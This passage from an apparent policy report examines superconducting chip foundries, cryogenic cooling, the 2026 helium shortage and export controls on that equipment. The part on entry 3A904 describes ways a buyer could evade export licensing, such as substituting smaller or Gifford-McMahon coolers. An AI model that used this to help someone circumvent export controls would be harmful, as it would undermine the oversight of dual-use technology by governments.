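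## The foundries that make superconducting circuits

Neuromorphic designers can use ordinary foundries, but superconducting digital chips come from only about half a dozen specialised production lines, most of them funded by governments. A government could easily refuse a customer access to a line it funds, but keeping a determined rival from building another would be much harder, because the equipment is old and widely available. China already has a small line.

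### Building a chip from niobium

Most of these chips use niobium, a metal that loses its electrical resistance below about 9 kelvin. The best-documented process belongs to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a government-funded research centre in Massachusetts. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Superconducting Integrated Circuits* (2020), a fact sheet, describes eight layers of niobium wiring, each 200 nanometres thick, with silicon dioxide between them. Even if all eight layers covered the whole of a 200 mm wafer, the niobium would weigh only

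$$314\ \text{cm}^2 \times 8 \times 0.00002\ \text{cm} \times 8.57\ \text{g/cm}^3 \approx 0.43\ \text{g}$$

Brazil, which mines most of the world's niobium, therefore has no more power over these chips than over lithium niobate wafers.

The Josephson junctions sit between two of the wiring layers. To make them, the factory deposits niobium and then a thin film of aluminium, and lets in a little oxygen. The oxygen turns the surface of the aluminium into an insulating barrier about 1 nanometre thick. The factory then adds more niobium on top and etches the stack into round pillars, the smallest 700 nanometres across.

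This kind of junction needs a resistor beside it to reset cleanly after it switches. The resistor makes the whole device about ten times larger, according to *Progress towards high-density superconductor digital logic* (Johnson, 2025), a talk about Lincoln's work.

The circuit also needs roughly one inductor for every junction. In these chips an inductor is a length of superconducting wire that helps hold or steer a pulse. Johnson gives a typical value of 5 picohenries for an older process in which the wire provided about 0.2 picohenries per micrometre. Each inductor therefore took about 25 micrometres of wire, many times the width of a junction. Lincoln is developing niobium nitride wires that could provide the same inductance in little more than a micrometre.

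### Why the junctions must be nearly identical

A junction switches when the current through it exceeds a limit called the critical current, $I_c$. For a round junction of diameter $d$,

$$I_c = J_c \times \frac{\pi d^2}{4}$$

where $J_c$ is the critical current per unit of area, which depends mainly on the barrier. The circuit keeps each junction just below its limit, and an arriving pulse pushes it over. If the limit is too low, the junction may switch when no pulse has arrived. If it is too high, the junction may miss a pulse or switch too late.

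The barrier is only a few atoms thick, and the current through it falls exponentially with thickness. Johnson says that stress and roughness in the niobium, and uneven grains in the aluminium, can also change the current. Hydrogen dissolved in the niobium can change it too, an effect that *Advanced Fabrication Processes for Superconducting Very Large Scale Integrated Circuits* (2015) examined at Lincoln.

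Rare outliers are also a problem in large circuits. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the worst of a million junctions will typically be about five standard deviations from the average. With a standard deviation of 2%, that junction's critical current would be about 10% above or below the average, and the designer has to make sure the circuit tolerates the difference.

Finer lithography alone would not make the junctions much smaller. Heat causes random switching if the critical current is too low, so designers usually set it at tens of microamperes. At Lincoln's standard $J_c$ of 100 microamperes per square micrometre, a 50-microampere junction must be about 0.8 micrometres across. A smaller junction needs a higher $J_c$, and therefore a thinner barrier.

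In *Development of Self-Shunted Josephson Junctions For a Ten-Superconductor-Layer Fabrication Process*, Tolpygo, Rastogi and colleagues (2023) discuss junctions about 0.25 micrometres across that have six times the usual critical current density ($J_c$) and would not need separate resistors. But a 10-nanometre error in diameter changes the critical current of a junction this size by about 8%, compared with 3% for a 0.7-micrometre one. The team did not know whether a factory could keep the variation low enough for a hundred million such junctions.

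Lincoln patterned its test junctions with a Canon machine that uses 248-nanometre light, a technique that chipmakers adopted in the 1990s. Its deposition and etching tools came from Applied Materials and are types that ordinary chip factories use. *Fabrication Process and Properties of Fully-Planarized Deep-Submicron Nb/Al-AlOx/Nb Josephson Junctions* (2014) says that circuit density had hardly improved in 25 years, partly because superconducting electronics received so little funding that developers lacked modern tools.

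### A record that has stood for years

The largest superconducting digital circuit on record has 809,000 junctions, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's web page *Superconducting Integrated Circuits*. The 2020 fact sheet gives the same number, but the circuit is probably older. *Properties of Unshunted and Resistively Shunted Nb/AlOx-Al/Nb Josephson Junctions* (2016) mentions a Lincoln circuit that stored 202,000 bits and had nearly a million junctions. Four junctions per bit would give 808,000, so the two are almost certainly the same circuit.

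The 2016 circuit was a shift register, a chain of identical cells that pass bits along. It tests manufacturing well because one bad cell can break the chain, but it does no calculation. Circuits that calculate are smaller and much less dense.

| Circuit or process | Junctions per square centimetre |
|---|---|
| Multiplier from Yokohama National University, 2025 | 41,000 |
| Standard logic cells for Lincoln's process | 500,000 |
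| Lincoln's shift register | 1.3 million |
| Lincoln's densest memory circuit | 4 million |
| What Lincoln's fabrication could fit in 2023 | 15 million |
| Lincoln's target for its next process | 100 million |

Tolpygo and colleagues blame poor design tools for much of the gap between what the factory can make and what designers put on a chip.

An H100 has about 100,000 times as many transistors as the record circuit has junctions, and packs them about 2,500 times as densely as the densest memory circuit packs its junctions. But a junction is not equivalent to a transistor, because junctions can switch much faster, while SFQ circuits need extra junctions to copy pulses and distribute the clock signal.

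The multiplier allows a more direct comparison. It has 1,624 junctions on 4 square millimetres and runs at 1 gigahertz. A 200 mm wafer has room for about 7,850 copies. If each multiplies 4-bit numbers, as its size suggests, and produces one result per clock cycle, the wafer's total processing performance would be at most

$$2 \times 7.85 \times 4 \approx 63$$

Matching one H100 would take about 250 wafers. At Lincoln's target density, one wafer could match about ten H100s, but with no room for memory.

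Defects also keep the chips small. Johnson reports about 0.3 fatal defects per square centimetre. If they fall at random, the fraction of good chips of area $A$ is

$$Y = e^{-0.3A}$$

About 93% of chips 5 millimetres square would work, but only 9% of chips as large as an H100 would. In *Extremely Large Area (88 mm X 88 mm) Superconducting Integrated Circuit (ELASIC)*, Das and colleagues (2023) report that superconducting chips are typically 5 to 10 millimetres on a side. They propose mounting many small chips on a carrier with superconducting wiring, so that a manufacturer can test each chip before assembly.

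### Who runs the lines

| Operator | Owner or main funder | Digital process | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Lincoln Laboratory, United States | US government | Eight niobium layers, 200 mm wafers | Government programmes and research partners |
| SEEQC, United States | Private investors, some of them Taiwanese | Niobium, 150 mm wafers | Companies, universities and governments |
| SkyWater, United States | IonQ | Six niobium layers, with junctions for custom work | Mainly quantum-computing companies |
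| AIST, Japan | Japanese government | Niobium, with Lincoln's standard current density | Includes Yokohama National University |
| imec, Belgium | Non-profit institute | Niobium titanium nitride, 300 mm wafers | Research partners |
| SIMIT, China | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Niobium, with a current density 50% above Lincoln's standard | Its own researchers |

Lincoln calls its digital line a research foundry. Outside teams design circuits using its process design kit, and several designs may share a wafer. The American defence and intelligence research agencies have paid for much of the work. The laboratory publishes no eligibility rule for the digital line, but some foreign researchers have used it. Johnson shows a filter that the laboratory made for the University of Waterloo in Canada.

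SEEQC sells more openly. It inherited its factory in New York State from Hypres, an older superconducting-electronics firm. SEEQC says the factory has made more than 5,000 chip designs and serves customers around the world.

In December 2025, SEEQC (2025) announced a second chip production line, with the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) in Taiwan. The partners will begin with technology transfer and process development. Chips from the new line will go to the United States for assembly with qubits and testing. Taiwan's Kinpo Group has invested in SEEQC. If the line succeeded, the Taiwanese government would gain some power over SEEQC's supply, although the company plans to keep its American factory.

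The American quantum-computing company IonQ completed its $1.8 billion purchase of the foundry SkyWater on 31 July 2026, according to Manufacturing Dive (2026). SkyWater is accredited to make sensitive chips for the Pentagon.

The purchase gave IonQ control over a supplier to its competitors. IonQ's own computers use trapped ions, while several of SkyWater's customers are developing superconducting machines. In *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, Meador (2026), a member of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered whether IonQ might restrict its rivals' access to SkyWater. He concluded that SkyWater was not a "must have" supplier, because quantum companies could use other foundries or build their own facilities. He is probably right about quantum computing as a whole, but his argument is weaker for superconducting digital logic, since many of the alternatives he mentions make other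 kinds of chip.

SkyWater offers six layers of niobium wiring as standard and adds junctions for customers who want superconducting logic, according to its *Lab to line, without leaving our fab*. One such customer is QuamCore, an Israeli start-up that wants to build a quantum computer with a million qubits. The Quantum Insider's *SkyWater Technology And QuamCore Announce Collaboration to Fabricate Digital Superconducting Controller* describes a multi-million-dollar contract to develop SFQ chips that control qubits. The companies announced it in November 2025 and expected the first results within 12 to 18 months. Qolab, another quantum company, will use the process for wiring, filters and amplifiers, according to Evertiq's *SkyWater partners with Qolab to advance superconducting technology* (2026).

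### Qubit lines are different

A production line that makes good qubits cannot necessarily make digital logic, though press reports often call any factory that makes Josephson junctions a quantum foundry. Qubits need materials that absorb very little energy, and they usually have only a few metal layers. Digital circuits need many layers of wiring, and they contain resistors and silicon dioxide that would quickly disturb a qubit's quantum state.

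Lincoln therefore runs a separate service for qubits. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *SQUILL Foundry* says the service supports more than 30 American research groups and has delivered over 400 devices. It serves the US research community, a much clearer access rule than the one for digital circuits. In Sweden, ConScience (2026) sells space on shared qubit wafers to outside customers. Its first schedule set delivery for June 2026, "pending export approval for some regions", so licensing already affects small research orders.

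SEEQC and QuamCore work on both sides of this division because they want to control qubits with digital chips. In March 2026 SEEQC reported a five-qubit processor joined to a separate digital control chip. Separating the two lets a company make each chip with a suitable process. These control chips account for much of the commercial interest in SFQ logic, so quantum computing could pay for factories that AI developers might later use.

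### Companies that want to sell AI chips

Great Sky, a start-up in Colorado, is developing superconducting chips for neural networks. The chips compute with analogue circuits and communicate with light, so they are closer to neuromorphic chips than to ordinary SFQ logic. *AI bubble driving interest in chip alternatives* (Jones, 2026) reported that the company raised $14 million and claims its design can process video more than a million times faster than conventional models on GPUs.

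The public evidence is much more modest. In October 2026 Great Sky and Brookhaven National Laboratory announced that a chip had processed data from a fusion experiment at a million samples a second, according to ExecutiveGov's *Brookhaven-Led Team Tests Superconducting AI Chip* (2026). An ordinary 3-gigahertz processor completes 3,000 clock cycles between samples at that rate, so the data rate alone does not prove that the task needs superconductors. A paper on the test is still in preparation.

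*Great Sky's High-Speed AI Chips Analyze Fusion Plasmas*, in Business News This Week, says the team designed and fabricated the chip but does not name a factory. The researchers previously worked at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which also makes superconducting devices in Colorado, so they may have used a government cleanroom.

Snowcap Compute, a Californian start-up that raised $23 million in 2025, wants to supply data centres. Two of its founders worked on superconducting chips at imec, so imec is a plausible source of prototypes, but Snowcap would need a larger manufacturer to supply data centres.

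### Who could lose access

The US government could close Lincoln's line to a foreign team by declining to make its chips. To close SEEQC's and SkyWater's lines, it would need export law. The US control list has long included superconducting digital circuits if a gate's switching time multiplied by its power is below $10^{-14}$ joules. Das and colleagues give a switching energy of about $2 \times 10^{-18}$ joules per bit, thousands of times lower, so the entry should cover almost any SFQ chip. Japan and the European Union have equivalent entries.

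Enforcement would be easy at the factory, because the operator receives the complete layout of every chip. It would be harder once the chip leaves, because a finished chip is smaller than a fingernail, but the user would still need a cooling machine, which is much easier to notice.

Refusing a customer would also do very little economic damage, because sales of superconducting digital chips are tiny and no commercial AI service depends on them. But refusals would most hurt start-ups like QuamCore and universities in friendly countries, which have few other foundries to use, and would hurt a Chinese team much less.

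### How long a rival would need

Lincoln improved quickly once it had standard tools. It was using a four-layer process in about 2013, offered an eight-layer process in 2014, and made its near-million-junction circuit by the end of 2016. A rival with an old 200 mm factory and experienced staff could perhaps get a basic process working in two or three years. It would need millions of dollars of equipment, whereas a leading-edge chip factory costs billions.

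Matching Lincoln's best results would probably take longer, because much of the necessary knowledge does not come with the tools. For example, niobium can trap small amounts of the surrounding magnetic field as it cools and becomes superconducting, and this trapped flux can make a perfectly manufactured circuit fail. Engineers leave gaps in the metal to hold the flux away from the junctions, but Johnson reports that closely spaced layers can stop this from working. Lincoln has built a special microscope to see where the flux goes. ITRI has decades of semiconductor experience, yet its project with SEEQC still begins with technology transfer.

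China can already make superconducting digital circuits. *Development of 15kA/cm² Fabrication Process for Superconducting Integrated Digital Circuits* (Ying, Ren and colleagues, 2023) describes a new process at the Shanghai Institute of Microsystem and Information Technology (SIMIT), which had already made several single-flux-quantum (SFQ) circuits with an earlier process. The new process has a higher current density than MIT Lincoln Laboratory's standard process, but that does not make it more advanced overall. The SIMIT team had successfully tested only a few small circuits, whereas Lincoln had made one with hundreds of thousands of junctions about seven years earlier.

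A foreign ban would therefore be unlikely to end China's research. The United States and Japan could slow it by withholding new equipment and spare parts, but SIMIT, like the owner of a photonics line, could probably buy older tools second-hand. SIMIT may also have improved since 2023.

Lincoln's progress has slowed, which gives others time to catch up. In its fact sheet, Lincoln planned to offer early access to a ten-layer process in 2018. In October 2025, Johnson still described the smaller junctions and inductors for that process as in development. If Lincoln can make them reliably enough for a useful AI processor, the US government will have a technology that a rival cannot copy simply by buying old tools.

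## Cooling to 4 kelvin: cryocoolers, refrigeration plants and helium-4

A laboratory can cool a superconducting digital chip to 4 kelvin (−269°C) with a small cooler and a compressor the size of a filing cabinet. A data centre would need an industrial helium plant, and these plants come from different companies and countries than the small coolers do. American export controls cover many of the small coolers but were not written for the plants. Helium became scarce in 2026, after Iran attacked Qatar's main gas complex, but modern coolers reuse their helium and need very little more.

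### The least work that cooling takes

Heat does not flow from a cold object to a warm room by itself, so a refrigerator has to do work to move it. Thermodynamics sets a minimum for that work. Heat $Q$ leaving an object at temperature $T_c$ carries entropy $Q/T_c$ with it, and total entropy can never fall. The refrigerator must therefore pass at least as much entropy to the room, at temperature $T_h$, by releasing the heat together with the work $W$ it has used:

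$$\frac{Q + W}{T_h} \geq \frac{Q}{T_c} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{W}{Q} \geq \frac{T_h - T_c}{T_c} = \frac{300 - 4.2}{4.2} \approx 70$$

Even a perfect refrigerator would use 70 watts of electricity to remove one watt of heat at 4.2 kelvin. At 45 kelvin it would use less than 6 watts, so designers try to remove heat at a warmer stage before it reaches the chips.

Real machines do much worse, and small ones do worst of all.

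| Machine | Cooling | Electricity per watt of cooling | Share of ideal efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage pulse-tube cooler | 1.5 W at 4.2 K | About 6,700 W | 1% |
| Helium plant | About 1 kW near 4.5 K | Roughly 300–500 W | 15–20% |
| One of the plants at CERN's Large Hadron Collider | 18 kW at 4.5 K | About 230 W | Nearly 30% |

The figure for the small cooler makes it look slightly less efficient than it is, because the same machine also removes about 40 watts at 45 kelvin. An ideal machine would need about 330 watts to provide the cooling of both stages. The real one uses about 10,000, so its efficiency is closer to 3% of the ideal.

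These differences could determine whether superconducting computing saves any energy. An H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules for each 16-bit operation. To break even, a superconducting chip attached to a small cooler would have to do the same operation with 1/6,700 of that energy. At the switching energy mentioned earlier, $2 \times 10^{-18}$ joules per bit, that is enough to switch about 50 bits. With a plant that uses 400 watts per watt of heat removed, the chip could switch almost 900 bits and still break even.

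Fifty is probably too few even for a 4-bit multiplication, since Yokohama's small multiplier has 1,624 junctions. The calculation ignores memory on both sides. It also doesn't rule the technology out, because some superconducting logic uses far less energy per switch. But a company that wanted to use less electricity than GPUs do would have a strong reason to buy a refrigeration plant.

### How a pulse-tube cooler works

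A compressor at room temperature supplies helium at high pressure and takes it back at low pressure. A rotating valve connects the cold part of the machine to each side in turn, about once a second.

When the high-pressure side opens, helium flows into the regenerator, a tube packed with metal mesh or tiny spheres. The packing is still cold from the previous cycle, so it cools the gas. The gas then passes a copper block attached to whatever needs cooling and enters the pulse tube, a hollow tube whose far end is at room temperature. The incoming gas compresses the gas already in the pulse tube, which heats up. Some of this hot gas leaves the far end through a narrow opening into a storage vessel and gives up its heat on the way.

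The valve then opens to the low-pressure side. The gas in the pulse tube expands and becomes colder than the copper block. It flows back past the block, absorbs heat from it, and returns through the regenerator, where it picks up the heat stored in the packing. The narrow opening makes the flow lag behind the pressure. Without this lag, the gas would warm the block on its way in about as much as it cooled the block on its way out.

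Coolers for 4 kelvin usually have two such stages. The second can reach about 3 kelvin, according to PostQuantum's *The Cryogenic Infrastructure That Makes (or Breaks) a Quantum Computer*, a consultancy-linked guide for buyers. Nothing solid moves at the cold end, so the cooler vibrates little and has few parts there that can wear out. The Gifford-McMahon cooler, an older design, has a sliding piston at the cold end. It vibrates more but is cheaper, and most hospital MRI scanners use one to keep their magnets cold.

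Both designs depend on compounds of rare-earth elements such as holmium, erbium and gadolinium, which fill the coldest part of the regenerator because ordinary metals store almost no heat near 4 kelvin. China refines most of the world's rare earths and has required export licences for gadolinium since April 2025. But a cooler probably contains less than a kilogram of these compounds, and its maker can choose among several of them, so a modest stockpile would protect the maker for years.

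### From hundreds of coolers to one plant

Suppose a superconducting computer dissipates 1 kilowatt at 4.2 kelvin. With coolers that each remove 1.5 watts, it would need

$$\frac{1{,}000\ \text{W}}{1.5\ \text{W}} \approx 667\ \text{coolers}$$

At 10 kilowatts each, the coolers would draw 6.7 megawatts. A helium plant that uses 400 watts of electricity per watt of cooling would provide the same cooling with 0.4 megawatts. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity would cost about $4.7 million a year for the coolers and about $280,000 for the plant.

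One kilowatt of heat at 4 kelvin is a reasonable amount for an AI machine. A computer producing that much heat would do the work of about 570 H100s if it only matched their energy efficiency, counting the refrigeration plant's electricity. Wires from room temperature would also bring in heat, even when the chips were idle. For a quantum computer with 100 to 200 qubits, PostQuantum recommends allowing for more than 0.7 watts of heat at the 4-kelvin stage, nearly half of what one cooler can remove.

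Technicians would also have to service about one of the 667 coolers a day if they followed PostQuantum's advice to replace a pulse tube's rotary valve and motor every 18 to 24 months. The largest system Bluefors currently sells, KIDE, has only nine pulse tubes.

In a refrigeration plant, compressors feed helium through large heat exchangers to a series of turbines. The gas cools as it expands because it gives up energy driving the turbines. It then passes through a valve, where part of it becomes liquid. Plants waste less energy than small coolers because turbines expand the gas more efficiently, and because a large machine has less surface for heat to leak through per watt of cooling. The smallest standard plants provide about 100 watts of cooling, so a buyer would probably switch from coolers to a plant somewhere below that.

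This switch is already under way in quantum computing. PsiQuantum, whose light detectors need cooling to a few kelvin, chose Linde to supply a refrigeration plant for the large machine it plans in Brisbane.

### Who makes the equipment

| Equipment | Main makers outside China | Chinese makers |
|---|---|---|
| Coolers for 4 kelvin | Sumitomo Heavy Industries (Japan); Cryomech (factory in New York State, owned by Bluefors of Finland); smaller makers in Japan and Germany | Pride Cryogenics, Nanjing |
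| Helium plants | Linde (cryogenics business in Switzerland); Air Liquide (France) | Fullcryo, a spin-off from the Chinese Academy of Sciences |

The cryocooler suppliers to watch for a laboratory with one superconducting chip are Sumitomo and Cryomech, and the governments to watch are those of Japan, the United States and Finland. A data centre would need a refrigeration plant, for which the main suppliers to watch are Linde and Air Liquide and the governments are those of Switzerland and France. Reliable market shares are not public for cryocoolers or refrigeration plants, but both markets look concentrated.

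Cryomech is another company whose factory and owner are in different countries. It makes pulse-tube coolers in New York State, and Bluefors, which bought it in 2023, puts them into refrigerators that it assembles in Finland. The US government can block exports of the coolers, and the Finnish government can block exports of the finished refrigerators.

The medical market makes small coolers harder to control. MRI manufacturers buy thousands a year, so an order for a few dozen Gifford-McMahon coolers would not look unusual. A Chinese buyer could also take them from old scanners. A kilowatt refrigeration plant is much easier to detect, because only a few companies could build one and the builder would have to send engineers to install it.

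China has domestic suppliers of both cryocoolers and refrigeration plants. Pride sells Gifford-McMahon coolers that provide 1.5 watts at 4.2 kelvin. In 2021, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences completed a plant that provides 2.5 kilowatts of cooling at 4.5 kelvin, more than twice what the example needs. Chinese equipment may be less efficient or less reliable than the best foreign machines, but there is little public evidence on this. A foreign export ban would at most delay a Chinese superconducting computer and raise its running costs, and the computer's chips and memory are much bigger obstacles than its cooling.

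### The American rule of September 2024

The United States began requiring licences for some of this equipment on 6 September 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) created entry 3A904, which covers two kinds of cooling equipment:

- systems that can provide at least 600 microwatts of cooling at or below 0.1 kelvin for more than 48 hours
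- two-stage pulse-tube coolers that can stay below 4 kelvin and provide at least 1.5 watts at or below 4.2 kelvin

The bureau was worried about quantum computers. It said researchers tend to use the weakest systems for basic science and the strongest to develop larger machines, but admitted that the distinction was not clear-cut. It based the first threshold on the systems then on the market.

Exporters need a licence for every destination, unless an exception applies. By default, the bureau approves sales to a group of close partners and refuses sales to countries of concern, including China. It decides other cases individually. The rule also covers re-exports, so it can apply when a foreign company wants to send an American cooler on to China.

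The Bureau of Industry and Security waives the licence for countries with equivalent rules. For cooling equipment, it listed Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom from the first day, Finland from 17 September and Norway from 1 November 2024. Finland mattered most because Bluefors is based there. Japan, where Sumitomo is based, was not on the list for coolers by 1 November, although it had already qualified for a related entry on chips that work at very low temperatures.

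In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security corrected several mistakes in the rule but did not change the entry on coolers. The larger change was the European Commission's *EU list of dual use items* (2025), which took effect on 15 November 2025 and is binding in all 27 member states. It added a common EU entry for cryogenic cooling, with the same thresholds as the American one.

The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* explains that the EU added controls for some risks that member states agreed on but international export-control groups could not approve unanimously. The main group for dual-use goods, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and makes decisions only with every member's consent. Like-minded governments have therefore had to copy one another's rules, which leaves gaps when one of them is slow to do so.

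### Would it cover a superconducting digital computer?

Entry 3A904 would cover some of the cooling equipment. It applies according to a cooler's performance, regardless of the buyer's purpose, so a 1.5-watt pulse-tube cooler needs a licence whether it will cool qubits, single-flux-quantum (SFQ) chips or a telescope's detectors.

| Equipment | Does entry 3A904 cover it? |
|---|---|
| Pulse tube, 1.5 W at 4.2 K | Yes |
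| Pulse tube, 1 W at 4.2 K | No |
| Gifford-McMahon cooler of any power | No |
| Helium plant at 4.5 K | No |
| Bluefors LD450sl, just over 450 microwatts at 0.1 K | Not as a system, but it may contain a pulse tube that is covered |
| Bluefors XLD1000sl, over 1,000 microwatts at 0.1 K | Yes |

A buyer could avoid the entry by using 1,000 one-watt pulse tubes instead of 667 larger ones, or by choosing Gifford-McMahon coolers. The vibration from Gifford-McMahon coolers is a serious problem for qubits but usually less of one for digital circuits, so they would suit an SFQ computer fairly well. The limits for pulse tubes therefore restrict quantum laboratories more than they would a company building superconducting digital computers.

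The omission of helium plants is a bigger gap, because any large machine would use one. An older entry on the American list, 1B231, might fill it. The entry includes helium refrigeration units that can reach 23 kelvin or below and remove more than 150 watts, and a kilowatt plant would meet both thresholds. But it covers equipment for facilities that handle tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons, so a lawyer could argue that it doesn't apply to a similar plant bought for a computer. Switzerland and France would also have to agree to any restriction, since the leading suppliers build their plants there.

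The computer's chips would need a separate licence. A buyer who made the chips in China would avoid that requirement, and the rules on cooling would then matter most.

### The helium shortage of 2026

Helium-4, the common form of helium, is a by-product of natural gas. It liquefies at 4.2 kelvin, and no other substance can replace it as the working gas at that temperature. The National's *Iran war puts 'endangered' helium supplies at risk as Qatar halts exports* (2026) gives US Geological Survey estimates of 81 million cubic metres a year for the United States and 63 million for Qatar. World production was about 190 million cubic metres in 2025, according to Zawya's *Helium prices soar as Qatar LNG halt exposes fragile supply chain*. These two countries' shares alone contribute about 2,900 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, well above the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

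Qatar's helium comes from Ras Laffan, the world's largest complex for liquefying natural gas. Iranian drones struck it on 2 March 2026, two days after the United States and Israel began their war on Iran, and Qatar's state energy company stopped production. On 4 March it declared force majeure, which released it from its delivery contracts. Further strikes later that month cut Qatar's annual helium exports by 14% and caused damage that will take years to repair, according to AP's *Iran war halts Qatar helium output, threatening global tech supply chains* (2026).

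The 14% loss is about 9 million cubic metres a year, less than 5% of world production, whereas the shutdown removed a third. If Qatar could restart its undamaged equipment and ship the helium out safely, most of the shortage would end long before the repairs were finished.

Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant, told The National that he expected other sources to replace only about half of Qatar's output. He said a new Russian plant and a storage site in Germany could supply up to a billion cubic feet (28 million cubic metres), and American storage caverns would add some more. The US government could not easily help, because it had sold its helium reserve to the gas company Messer in 2024.

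Helium is also difficult to store because suppliers usually ship it as a liquid, which slowly evaporates in its container. The head of the helium developer Avanti told Zawya that a supplier has about 45 days to deliver it. The containers already at sea delayed the shortage by several weeks, which gave Asian buyers time to prepare. South Korea bought 64.7% of its helium from Qatar in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*.

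Spot prices doubled within weeks. Cailian Press's *美伊冲突以来，氦气价格已翻三倍* (2026) reported that by 19 October they had tripled, to between $600 and $1,200 per thousand cubic feet. Most customers probably paid less. Kornbluth puts spot sales at only about 2% of the market in normal times. The rest is sold under long-term contracts, whose prices usually change more slowly.

The supply situation in late 2026 is unclear. Cailian Press describes the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf, as still closed, but also reports that some shipping and some helium production resumed in the second half of the year. Both were clearly far below normal. American helium exports had risen by 70% since the war began, and suppliers were drawing on underground stores. In *Helium demand balloons as Mideast supplies deflate* (Krugel, 2026), Karen Hui of the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada argued that Qatar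 would probably not restart fully until it was confident that the strait was safe.

Russia made the shortage worse by restricting helium exports to meet its own military needs, according to Krugel. That is a deliberate export control, unlike Qatar's loss of exports in an attack. The United States has gained power over helium because it is the largest producer and companies in South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore are asking it for supplies. But using that power would hurt allied chip factories and hospitals first.

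### What a closed-cycle machine needs

A pulse-tube cooler circulates the same helium for years. If the cooler, its compressor and its hoses hold 30 litres of gas at 16 times atmospheric pressure, that is 0.48 cubic metres at atmospheric pressure, worth about $20 at the top of October's price range. Filling all 667 coolers would cost less than $14,000. Small cylinders of very pure helium cost several times more than bulk gas, but even at that price the total would be tiny compared with the cost of the coolers.

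A refrigeration plant holds more helium than a cryocooler. If the plant and the computer together held the equivalent of 2,000 litres of liquid helium, filling them would take about 1,500 cubic metres of helium gas, worth $64,000. If 10% leaked each year, replacing it would cost another $6,400 annually.

A machine that let its helium escape would be in a very different position. Removing one watt at 4.2 kelvin boils away about 1.4 litres of liquid an hour, and each litre becomes about 0.75 cubic metres of gas. At 1 kilowatt, the yearly loss would be

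$$1{,}000 \times 1.4 \times 0.75 \times 8{,}760 \approx 9\ \text{million cubic metres}$$

This is nearly 5% of world helium production, about as much as the lasting damage at Ras Laffan took out of production. A large superconducting computer would therefore have to reuse its helium even when helium was cheap.

The experts interviewed during the crisis were mostly unworried about modern machines. Ilana Wisby, a former chief executive of Oxford Quantum Circuits, told Tech Monitor that most superconducting quantum systems already use closed-cycle refrigerators and that other scientific users of helium would feel the shortage sooner. An Indian commentary, QOSHE's *A Helium Shock to India's Quantum Technology Ambitions* (2026), warns that closed-cycle coolers still face price shocks. They do, but the sums above suggest that the shocks are too small to matter much. The commentary's greater concern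 is helium-3, a far rarer isotope that only millikelvin refrigerators need and that has a separate supply chain.

The operator of a new machine could still have trouble getting helium for the first fill. In a shortage, suppliers ration helium by use, and Kornbluth expected MRI and rocket companies to receive all they needed and chipmakers about 95%. He did not say where a start-up with a new plant would rank, but without an existing contract it might have to wait or pay the spot price.

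The shortage could also affect chip production before it affects the coolers. Chip factories blow helium across the back of a wafer to keep its temperature even during etching, and AP quotes a South Korean professor as saying that current processes have no workable replacement. Superconducting foundries use much of the same etching equipment. A small government-funded line might need only a few cylinders, but it would have to keep buying them as long as it made chips.

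Spare parts would give a foreign government more power over a running computer than helium would. Every year, a compressor needs a new adsorber, the filter that removes oil from the helium. An owner cut off from the manufacturer could draw on a stock of spares, take parts from other machines or hire Chinese engineers to make copies, but a large installation with none of these options would start losing coolers within about two years. Entry 3A904 does not list valves, motors or adsorbers, so a government that wanted to exploit this dependence would probably need a broader rule or a ban on dealing with the buyer.

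## Helium-3 and dilution refrigerators

Some quantum computers need helium-3, a rare form of helium, to cool to about 10 millikelvin, a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero. Photonic processors, neuromorphic chips and superconducting digital chips do not need it. The superconducting digital chips run at 4 kelvin, which refrigerators that use ordinary helium can reach. A government that controlled all the world's helium-3 could therefore slow the building of certain quantum computers, but could not prevent people from running AI models.

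### Why 4 kelvin is too warm for a qubit

A typical superconducting qubit has two energy states, separated by the energy of a microwave at about 5 gigahertz. Heat can push the qubit into the upper state by accident. The ratio of the chances of finding it in the upper and lower states is

$$\frac{P_{\text{upper}}}{P_{\text{lower}}} = e^{-hf/kT}$$

where $h$ is Planck's constant, $f$ the microwave frequency, $k$ Boltzmann's constant and $T$ the temperature. At 4 kelvin the ratio is 0.94, so the qubit's state is almost random. It falls to 0.09 at 100 millikelvin and to about six in a million at 20 millikelvin.

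The junctions in single flux quantum (SFQ) logic are much harder to disturb. Switching a junction with a critical current of 50 microamperes takes nearly 1,800 times the typical thermal energy at 4.2 kelvin.

Silicon spin qubits usually need millikelvin temperatures too, but many other quantum computers do not. The consultant Marin Ivezic (2026), in *Helium-3 and Quantum Computing's Coldest Problem*, points out that trapped-ion and neutral-atom machines do not use dilution refrigerators, and that photonic ones need to cool only their light detectors, to a few kelvin. Forecasts that treat helium-3 as a requirement of quantum computing in general are therefore mistaken. Companies like QuamCore, which want to control superconducting qubits with SFQ chips, would still need helium-3, but to cool the qubits rather than because of the chips.

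### How dilution cooling works

A pulse-tube cooler first brings the refrigerator to about 4 kelvin. Further cooling condenses the helium-3 and helium-4 inside into a liquid mixture. Below about 870 millikelvin the mixture separates into two layers, with nearly pure helium-3 floating on a layer that is mostly helium-4.

Even close to absolute zero, the lower layer holds about 6.6% helium-3. A single helium-3 atom binds a little more strongly to helium-4 than to other helium-3 atoms, so some always dissolve. But helium-3 atoms are fermions, particles that cannot share a quantum state, so each extra atom has to take a state with higher energy. At 6.6%, dissolving another atom no longer lowers the energy.

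A helium-3 atom absorbs heat when it crosses from the upper layer into the lower one, much as a molecule does when it evaporates. To keep atoms crossing, the machine must remove helium-3 from the lower layer. A pipe connects that layer to the still, a warmer chamber at about 0.7 kelvin. Helium-3 evaporates there much more readily than helium-4, and the machine pumps off the vapour, cleans it and returns it to the upper layer.

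With perfect heat exchangers, the cooling power in watts is about

$$\dot{Q} = 84\,\dot{n}\,T^2$$

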